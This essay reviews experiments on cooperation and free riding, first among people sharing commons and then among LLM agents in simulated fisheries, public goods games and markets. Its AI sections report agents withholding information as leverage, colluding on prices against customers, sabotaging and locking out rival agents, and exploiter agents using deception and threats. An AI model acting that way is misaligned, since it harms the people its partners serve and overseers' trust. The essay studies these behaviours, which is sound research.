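| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
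|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. Seeing what each person contributed did not by itself raise contributions. Players without the punishment stage normally saw only their group's total, but when Fehr and Gächter ran two extra sessions in which players saw individual contributions and couldn't punish, people gave no more than before.

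Players mostly punished those who gave less than the rest of the group. In the groups that stayed together, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of their earnings for that round. Punished players in these groups gave more in the next round 89% of the time.

Punishment also worked on the people who behaved most like optimising agents. Fehr and Gächter found that players who gave nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment contributed 10 to 12 tokens more when punishment was allowed.

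But an optimising agent would never have punished anyone. The punisher gives up tokens and, in the last round, can't benefit later from doing so. Fehr and Gächter cite a model in which a selfish minority is enough to prevent cooperation when nobody can punish, but a minority who care about fairness can enforce full cooperation when punishment is possible. The threat that restrained the selfish players therefore depended on players who were not purely selfish.

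Punishment also took time to raise earnings. Groups that could punish earned less at first, because of the tokens they spent and destroyed. Those that kept the same members were ahead from the fourth round, but those whose members kept changing were ahead only in the last two. By the end, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% in the stable groups and 10% in the others.

### Would people choose to join a group that punishes?

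Fehr and Gächter imposed the punishment stage on their players, but in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players decide whether to have one. The 84 participants played 30 rounds in groups of 12. At the start of each round, every player chose to join either a community without sanctions or one whose members could reward and punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one.

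At first only 37% chose the community with sanctions, and they earned less than the others. By the last round 93% had joined it. They were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earning 51.4, close to the maximum of 52 without rewards. The few who remained in the other community contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. Five cities met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the final round. In Oxford and Warsaw, those who chose sanctions earned only slightly more than the others, and the difference could have been due to chance. Sanctions took longer to pay off in Valencia, where average contributions reached only 10.7 tokens.

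In the original experiment, only about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors. The others let someone else do the punishing and still benefited from it, which is second-order free riding. This free riding did no visible damage in the experiment, perhaps because there was little left to punish once nearly everyone contributed.

In both experiments, players could join a ready-made community that had sanctions, and they saw every round how its members were doing. The experiments therefore support the claim that people will move to such a community once they can see that it works. The first members had to accept lower earnings for several rounds, and a real community might not survive long enough to attract anyone else.

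### Talk, fines and both

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had to restrain their use of a common resource. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine each other and groups that could do both.

Eight players each received tokens that they could invest in a safe market, at 5 cents a token, or in a shared one. If they put X tokens into the shared market altogether, it paid them

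23X − 0.25X² cents,

divided in proportion to what each had invested. The group earned most when X was 36. Selfish players should have invested 64 between them. At 72 the shared market paid no more than the safe one, so the rent was gone, as in Gordon's fishery.

When players had 10 tokens each and could not talk, groups got 37% of the possible gain over investing only in the safe market. With 25 tokens each, they got −3%, so they would have earned slightly more by leaving the shared market alone. They tended to raise their investments in the shared market until returns dropped sharply, then cut back and start again.

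Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives these results for groups with 25 tokens per player:

| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Fine each other | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled out the improvement |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Agree on their own investments and fines | 93% |

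Once players with 10 tokens could talk, they got close to 100% of the possible gain and broke their agreements only 5% of the time. With 25 tokens, when there was more to gain from cheating, they broke them 13% of the time. Talk should make no difference to optimising agents, because each can promise restraint and then invest as much as before. Nobody could see who had broken a promise, and nobody could punish it except with words. Players scolded the unknown offenders ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and this often got them to keep the agreement again.

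Fines without talk helped the players much less, partly because they hadn't agreed on how much each person should invest. Some players who were fined also took revenge on people they suspected of fining them.

The best result is less certain than it looks, partly because only six groups had the chance to make their own rules and all the players had taken part in earlier rounds of the experiment. Four groups agreed on investments and fines, got 93% of the possible gain and broke their agreements 4% of the time. The other two did not agree on both, got 56% and defected 42% of the time. The rules may have caused this difference, but groups that can agree on rules may also be better at cooperating anyway.

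### How Japanese villages guarded their forests

Ostrom had already found similar ingredients outside the laboratory. Ostrom (1990) compared long-lasting commons in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines with others that had failed or were struggling. In *Governing the Commons*, she identified eight features that the lasting ones had in common:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
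2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more to its upkeep.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and they either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
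7. The government respects the users' right to organise.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, local organisations work within larger ones.

The Japanese case, which Ostrom took from the political scientist Margaret McKean, shows how the monitoring and penalties worked. For centuries, thousands of villages held forests and mountain meadows in common. Villagers collected timber, thatch, fodder and firewood there, and each village decided when people could enter and how much they could take.

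Many villages hired "detectives", who patrolled the commons on horseback in pairs, while in others the eligible men took turns patrolling. A detective who caught someone cutting grass out of season could demand cash and sake on the spot and keep them. For more serious offences, the village confiscated the offender's harvest, horse and tools, and returned the horse and tools only after the offender paid a fine. Someone who kept breaking the rules could be ostracised in stages and finally banished.

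The detectives also used their judgement. One of them told McKean about finding some thirty people, including members of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. They still had to pay, but they gave the money to the village school instead of buying the usual sake.

A bottle of sake is too small a penalty to deter someone who cares only about the gain from cheating. Ostrom argues that most villagers were willing to follow the rules as long as others did. A small penalty reminded the offender that people were watching and reassured everyone else that they weren't being exploited. This fits the laboratory evidence, where most players were conditional cooperators and gave less when they thought others were giving less. The village had heavier penalties for anyone who wasn't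 willing to follow the rules.

Letting the detectives keep the sake also gave them a reason to do their job, which reduced second-order free riding. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows on the alpine pastures similarly kept half the money. Törbel's rule was also easy to check. From 1517, no villager could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter, and his neighbours could see how much hay he had.

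McKean found no Japanese commons that had suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons. But the cases were not a random sample. Ostrom chose the long-lasting ones because they had lasted, and they might have shared features unrelated to their success. Her comparison with less successful cases helps, because the groups that clearly failed had at most three of the eight features. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) later reviewed 91 studies of community resource management and also found good support for the principles. None of this evidence came from experiments, however, and groups whose resource is easy to manage may find it easier both to agree on rules and to last.

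### When governments took over

Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Ostrom describes how local rules about who could use a forest or fishery lost their legal force, while governments had too little money and staff to enforce new ones. In practice, anyone could use the resources the state now owned. Researchers documented the damage to forests in Thailand, Nepal, India and parts of Africa.

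The quality of the equipment didn't determine the outcome either. A study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found that farmers who ran their own canals, built from mud, rocks and sticks, got better harvests than those served by modern concrete works under national agencies. The comparison shows that expensive engineering can't make up for a badly run system, but it doesn't prove that farmers manage better, because the government may have built its systems in more difficult places.

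The collapse of the northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, shows that a rich country with inspectors and scientists can also fail to prevent overfishing. Foreign trawlers had already depleted the stock when Canada extended its control over fishing to 200 nautical miles from the coast in 1977. The government then set an annual limit on the total catch. Its scientists relied partly on how much cod trawlers caught per hour, which stayed high because crews were getting better at finding the remaining shoals. The scientists therefore overestimated the stock and recommended limits that were too high.

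Inshore fishers complained during the 1980s that their catches were falling, but the government kept relying on its estimates. In 1989 the scientists recognised their mistake and advised a limit of about 125,000 tonnes. The minister, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work. It reopened the fishery commercially only in 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes. *What Can Be Learned from the Collapse of a Renewable Resource?* (Hutchings and Myers, 1994) concluded that overfishing had caused the collapse, although others put more weight on unusually cold water.

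The limit on cod catches was too high, so better enforcement would not have saved the cod. People who didn't depend on the fish set the limit, with little input from those who did. Fishers might have made the same mistake, since many of them also opposed cuts.

### Do catch shares prevent collapse?

A limit on the total catch leaves crews racing to take their part before others do. By the early 1990s, crews in Alaska were landing most of a year's halibut in a season of two or three days. Catch shares end the race by giving each boat, company or community a fixed fraction of the total, which the holder can often sell. After Alaska introduced them in 1995, the halibut season lasted about eight months.

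Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, examined 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its highest recorded level. By 2003, the 121 fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to be collapsed as the rest. They estimated that if all fisheries had adopted catch shares in 1970, about 9% would have collapsed by 2003 instead of 27%.

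However, governments may have chosen to introduce catch shares in fisheries that were already in better condition. The researchers compared similar fisheries in the same regions to allow for this, but they couldn't rule it out. Catches are also an imperfect measure of how many fish are left. Essington (2010), who studied North American fisheries directly, found that catch shares made catches and fishing pressure steadier from year to year but did not generally increase the number of fish.

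The effect of the shares is also hard to separate from that of the limit and the inspections that accompany them. Someone who owns 1% of a fishery has a reason to support a sensible limit, because a healthier stock makes the share more valuable. But if that owner secretly lands an extra tonne, they get all the money from it and bear only about 1% of the damage. An optimising owner will therefore want strict limits for everyone and still cheat if nobody is checking.

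Individual shares of a quota also cannot make up for a quota that is too high. The large companies that trawled for northern cod held such shares from the early 1980s, and the stock still collapsed.

### What Ostrom refuted

Ostrom argued against the belief that people who share a resource will overuse it unless an outside authority intervenes. She attributed this belief to three assumptions: that users care only about immediate gains, that experts can easily design good rules for them, and that organisation needs central direction. The Japanese villages contradict all three. Feeny and colleagues distinguish resources that anyone may use from those that a community controls. Hardin's pasture is open to anyone, so his argument doesn't apply to a village that can exclude outsiders and limit how much its own members use.

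But the lasting commons that Ostrom studied had boundaries, monitors and penalties, so they don't show that communities can do without coercion. Hardin's phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" fairly describes a village that hires its own detectives to enforce its rules. Ostrom disagreed with Hardin's followers mainly about who should make and enforce the rules.

Local control is not always enough. Even a village that can guard a mountainside can't protect fish that migrate past hundreds of other villages, and powerful families may run local institutions for their own benefit. Ostrom therefore favoured overlapping authorities, in which local groups make most of their own rules while larger bodies provide scientific information, settle conflicts and manage what no single group can.

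Her evidence also comes from people, most of whom kept their promises even when they could have gained by breaking them. She thought the standard model of selfish, calculating agents worked well in some settings, such as competitive markets, but described users of a commons poorly. Where users do fit that model, talk and a bottle of sake would do little. The group would need penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating, and someone with a reason to impose them.

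## Do AI agents exploit cooperative partners?

Researchers have given AI agents the same kinds of dilemma that economists gave to people. Most of these agents are LLM agents, programs that use a large language model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. Some free ride, while others contribute more than any optimising agent would. How they behave depends on the model, the instructions and how the experimenter describes the game. Some of the worst failures are not exploitation.

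### Sharing a simulated lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later teams have reused. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish a shared lake. The fish regrow as in the earlier example of five crews, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and then talk. The fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain, and a group survives if its fishery lasts 12 months. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

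The instructions encouraged neither greed nor restraint. Across the three versions, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, surviving in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus survived in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, but most of the others emptied the resource within a month or two.

Piatti and colleagues found signs that poor foresight contributed to these early collapses, which look like greed. When they asked models to choose a catch with no other agents involved, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on such questions also made the resource last longer. Among the stronger models, groups that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more than groups that could.

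The researchers also tested an idea from moral philosophy, that people should ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, less would be left next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which they had been bad at working out, so it could have helped a selfish but patient agent as much as a considerate one.

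### What later models did with the lake

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months in every run. GPT-4o-mini managed only one month without the extra sentence, but all 12 with it.

A second version of the game kept the mathematics but changed the story. Instead of catching fish from a shared lake, housemates had to remove trash before it made their house unlivable. Eleven models played both versions. Only three saved the lake in every run, but eight saved the house in every run. An agent that worked out its payoff correctly would have done equally well in both, so the story must have affected the agents' choices.

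Newer models don't all manage the lake well. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. A full lake could supply 50 units a round and the five agents needed 35, but the groups got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs. When the lake gradually shrank, leaving just enough fish over the whole game, they did so in 5% of runs. When the agents could write and vote on their own rules, the success rate rose from 52.5% to 75%, a gain that could be due to chance, and the rate with the shrinking lake stayed at 5%.

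### Free riding by reasoning models

The public goods game is a better test of selfishness than a fishery, because even selfish agents may have reason to preserve a fishery, while an optimising agent contributes nothing in a single round of the game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) adapts the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which players choose between a community with sanctions and one without.

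Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds and could not talk to each other. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and each community multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among them. In the community with sanctions, members got another 20 tokens per round that they could keep or spend on rewards and punishments. These worked as in the original experiment. Each agent earned 12 fewer tokens per round if everyone contributed nothing than if everyone contributed everything. The prompts explained the rules but didn't tell the agents what to aim for.

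The researchers compared ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riding | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
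| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The people in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, so only Llama matched them. Every ordinary model gave more than any reasoning model. The reasoning models failed in different ways. o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero over the rounds, o1-preview's swung up and down, and o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened.

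The agents also had to explain their choices. One o1-mini agent wrote that without sanctions, giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents used cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often in groups where cooperation grew than in groups where it declined. Such explanations may not give the real cause of a model's choice, but here they fit what the agents did.

Some of the cooperation may have resulted from a mistake. A Llama agent justified giving all 20 tokens by saying that this would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a community of seven, a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. Unless other members' rewards make up the difference, the argument is wrong, and a model better at arithmetic might stop contributing.

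### Does ability make agents exploit?

The table suggests that it does, but reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in other ways too. The comparison within o3-mini is cleaner because only the amount of reasoning changed. Contributions rose with reasoning effort in that comparison. Free riding was also highest at high effort, although the researchers could afford only one run at that setting and one with o1-preview.

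Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested agents that had no incentive to free ride. Ten agents had to complete tasks using information that other agents held. A sender kept a copy of whatever it sent, so it lost nothing by helping, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect play would have completed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, completed 79%. Across eight models, performance was almost uncorrelated with general ability.

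When the researchers made the system answer every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do its own part of the work. Its private notes show why it did worse without this change. In 39% of them, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did this. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output.

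Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini were unwilling to share. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. It did badly only when the system sent out requests automatically, and that change may have disrupted its play in some other way. Even o3 wasn't behaving like an optimising agent, because it haggled although it gained nothing by withholding.

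### Cooperation that doesn't adapt

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite problem in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses all their savings with probability p.

Splitting the target equally leaves each player with 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) units on average, where p is the risk of losing everything. The group should therefore contribute when p is above one half and keep its money when p is below one half. Four of the five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although this had no benefit for anyone.

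These agents were clearly not optimising their own payoffs. They weren't clearly prosocial either, because a prosocial agent has no reason to give up any of its payoff when there is no danger to prevent. Several of the models could also correctly identify which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, but played the same way regardless.

Telling the agents that only their own cash mattered changed some of this. Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3. At 10% risk it still paid about 20, although keeping everything would have left it with 36 on average. An agent that strongly dislikes risk might do the same. Only GPT-5.6 Luna responded to the size of the risk, paying 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

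Luna also paid less when its partners were generous. It gave 10.5 units when grouped with five agents running on Grok 4.20, which routinely overpaid. Luna wasn't exploiting them, though its low payment resembles free riding. Five Grok agents paying their usual amount would pass the target without help, so Luna saved its own money without leaving them worse off.

Ability therefore doesn't determine whether an agent exploits its partners. Instructions and framing have large effects. In Rehm's experiments, changing one sentence raised agents' approval of their own expulsion from 2.5% to 91%. The choice of game matters too. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites the CoopEval benchmark, in which, unlike the steady contributors in the collective-risk game, every model defected in every dilemma unless a formal mechanism supported cooperation.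 A developer who sees agents cooperate in one setting can't assume they will cooperate in another.

### One exploiter in a cooperative group

Even if most agents cooperate, a few exploiters may be enough to ruin a group. Piatti and colleagues had four GPT-4o agents share a resource for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others. Survival fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 units to 35. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

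Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, designed agents to be more determined in exploiting others. They listed six kinds of uncooperative behaviour: greed, deception, threats, spiteful punishment, grabbing first and panic buying. For each, a language model wrote several plans covering the whole game. The system discarded plans that broke the rules or didn't fit the behaviour, then chose the one that scored best on profit, persuasiveness, difficulty of detection and faithfulness to the behaviour. After every round, it revised the plan based on what the other players had said and done.

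One such agent joined three ordinary ones in GovSim. The table gives averages over all six behaviours.

| Model | Survival without an exploiter | Survival with one | Average months with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 80% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Mistral-Large | 33% | 20% | 4.6 |

The two GPT models never overused the lake without an exploiter, but adding one cut the average GPT-4.1-mini agent's total catch from 120 units to 48. Exploiters destroyed the resource fastest through greed or by grabbing first, and more slowly through deception. The group's score for overall health fell to about half its usual level when the exploiter had a plan that nobody had checked or scored, and to less than a quarter when the plans were selected and checked.

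These groups could complain and negotiate, but they couldn't fine or expel the exploiter. The results therefore show how fragile cooperation is when agents can defend it only by talking, but not what would happen in a group with boundaries and penalties like those of the Japanese villages.

Agents can cause harm on this scale without bad intent. Curvo and colleagues had two GPT-4o-mini agents share a lake with three DeepSeek-V3 agents. The GPT-4o-mini agents overfished in the first month and agreed to cut back once the others explained the problem, but the lake still collapsed in two of the three runs. With only one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake always survived.

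In the collective-risk game, the model Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, whether or not the group still needed the money. A single Qwen agent among five fair-share players running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite caused the group to miss the target in 19 of 30 games. Groups whose members paid a little extra could absorb the shortfall. A group that contributes exactly enough depends on every member and, like the fishing quota, has no margin for error.

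### When a better agent gets a better deal

AI agents can also gain at the expense of the people other agents represent. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a market for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then haggled without further human involvement. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

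Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large because the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

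The employees didn't notice, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the result they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to its results.

Both sides delivered what they had promised, and both may have gained from the trade, so this was not exploitation in the strict sense. It is closer to the extortion that Press and Dyson described, where the weaker partner still does better by dealing but gets less of the surplus. Opus simply bargained better, though, with no plan to extort anyone. The unequal markets were simulations, so nobody lost real money. But a partner who can't tell that a deal is bad has no reason to leave or demand better terms, which are the main defences available without an outside authority.

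### Sellers that collude against their customers

Agents can also cooperate too well with each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard model of such a market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

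When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. Distinguishing collusion from competition would require knowing how far the silent sellers' price stayed above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

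Selfish agents can cooperate by colluding. These sellers sought only their own profit, but playing a repeated game gave them a reason not to undercut one another, at their customers' expense. Making agents more cooperative towards each other could therefore make the problem worse, unless they also consider outsiders' interests. Ng and Shen describe one proposed remedy, an automated monitor that imposes escalating penalties on colluding sellers.

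### Clumsy coordination and planted conflict

Two other experiments by Anthropic produced failures that are easy to mistake for exploitation. In the first, agents had to submit their jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They responded by requesting access up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

None of the agents waited their turn in the queue, so none was exploiting partners who did. They all reacted to the same situation in the same way and obstructed each other. A shared forum or a simple queueing rule might fix this without changing any agent's goals. Anthropic also found agents behaving alike in other settings. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication,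 all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

In the second experiment, the instructions created the conflict. Anthropic told three agents running on the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, so only one could succeed. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another.

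How the conflicts ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each:

- With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.
- With Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most ended within two hours.
- With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended when one agent locked the others out, or never ended.

In some truces, a Mythos agent had locked the others out and then restored their access. Some groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language was fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. One agent privately considered which tests would look neutral but favour its own language.

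This experiment shows that agents will harm each other to finish an assignment, even without being told to. It doesn't measure how readily agents exploit a partner, because no agent was free-riding on the others' contributions. Giving three human employees incompatible orders would probably cause conflict too. The newer models were better at stopping, though they could also take control faster.

### Does training in isolation make agents uncooperative?

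Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, trace such failures to the way developers build AI. Solipsism is the philosophical view that only one's own mind certainly exists. They call training "solipsistic" if it assumes that the world doesn't react to what the system does, that conditions after release will match those in training, and that other agents are just part of the environment. A fixed set of exam questions, for example, doesn't react to a student's answers.

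The assumptions fail once people, companies and other AI systems respond. Trivedi and colleagues imagine booking agents that make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go hungry even though tables are empty. Each agent does well by its own measure, but its strategy works only until others react. The paper argues that more capable systems will make this worse, because they exploit patterns more thoroughly and give everyone else a stronger reason to change their behaviour.

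Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system could not reliably predict how others will react, because the situation will be new, people will change their behaviour in response to the predictions, and there are too many possible combinations to calculate. Prediction therefore can't guarantee cooperation. But people cooperate without predicting each other perfectly, so these limits don't show that a system trained on fixed data will fail to cooperate.

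The experiments give the argument mixed support. The flooded queue fits it well, since asking constantly works only if nobody else does it. So does the collective-risk game, where most models stuck to a habit that suited some levels of risk and not others. But several models shared the lake perfectly, nearly all the conflicts between Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce, and the colluding sellers adjusted to each other easily. Trivedi and colleagues can accept that last result, because they use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society settles on good arrangements, and high prices are a bad arrangement. But this definition is so broad that almost any bad outcome for society counts in favour of their claim, which makes it harder to test.

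A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on fixed tasks and the other with partners that adapt, and then compare them in the same games. None of these experiments did that. Anthropic doesn't say what made Mythos 5 better at reaching a truce, so the improvement could have come from general ability, training with other agents or something else.

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that competition weeds out uncooperative systems only when agents meet repeatedly, can identify each other and can build reputations, conditions that AI agents often lack. Huynh and colleagues' results suggest that population size also matters. They used the payoffs from their games to simulate agents copying whichever model earns more. In a population of six, all in the same game, the model that contributed least came to dominate. At 90% risk, groups formed this way reached the target in 47% of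 games, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share dominated at moderate and high risk. A company that ranks agents only against their own teammates may therefore keep the ones that contribute least.

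## Which rules and sanctions restrain AI agents?

Most agents in those experiments could only respond to an exploiter by talking. Other researchers have given agents contracts, regulators, courts and police. Some of these remedies reduce what an agent gains by cheating, others make cheating impossible, and others only tell the agent not to cheat.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms, using agents instructed to maximise their own points. In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing.

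Under repetition, the same agents meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents change partners every round but can see what each new partner did before.

Mediation lets an agent delegate its move to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing its own move. Delegating is also safe, because an agent whose partner doesn't delegate gets what it would have got by defecting.

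A contract adds payments that depend on what the agents do. If a lone defector must pay its partner 1.5 points, both end up with 1.5, and each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. In the experiments, the agents themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which proposal to use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can solve such dilemmas in principle. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can make that outcome an equilibrium too, although repetition and reputation do so only if another round is likely enough. The proof relies on the threat that if anyone deviates from the better outcome, everyone will go back to the original equilibrium. But universal defection is still an equilibrium as well, because if all the agents expect one another to defect and to reject every contract,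 none of them gains by acting differently.

The experiments show how often agents reached the better outcome. The other three games were a three-player public goods game, a game about trusting someone with an investment, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name prices and the player with the lower price earns a bonus. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In the table, 0% means that agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated.

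| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch to the models that earn most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the record of partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except the old GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, by contrast, ordinary models contributed generously. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because that study's prompts didn't tell the agents what to aim for.

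The last column comes from a simulation using the replicator equation. Without a mechanism, competition between the models removed the remaining cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperating benefited self-interested agents, so competition instead removed the models that failed to cooperate.

Reputation worked poorly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with a newcomer with no record. Information about whom a partner had played against made the results worse, although the theorem relies on that information.

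### Mediators, courts and punishment in a marketplace

Contracts worked less well in a more complicated setting. Ng and Shen built a marketplace for 18 self-interested agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. The agents therefore had to barter, but an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. During the 200 rounds, programs that always cheated joined in three waves, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders.

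| Mechanism | How it works | Average honest agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Completes a trade for certain if both sides delegate it | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Warns, fines and then suspends agents that often cheat | 1,288 |
| Talk only | Agents can warn one another | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that fails to deliver pays 6 points | 1,130 |
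| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 1,105 |
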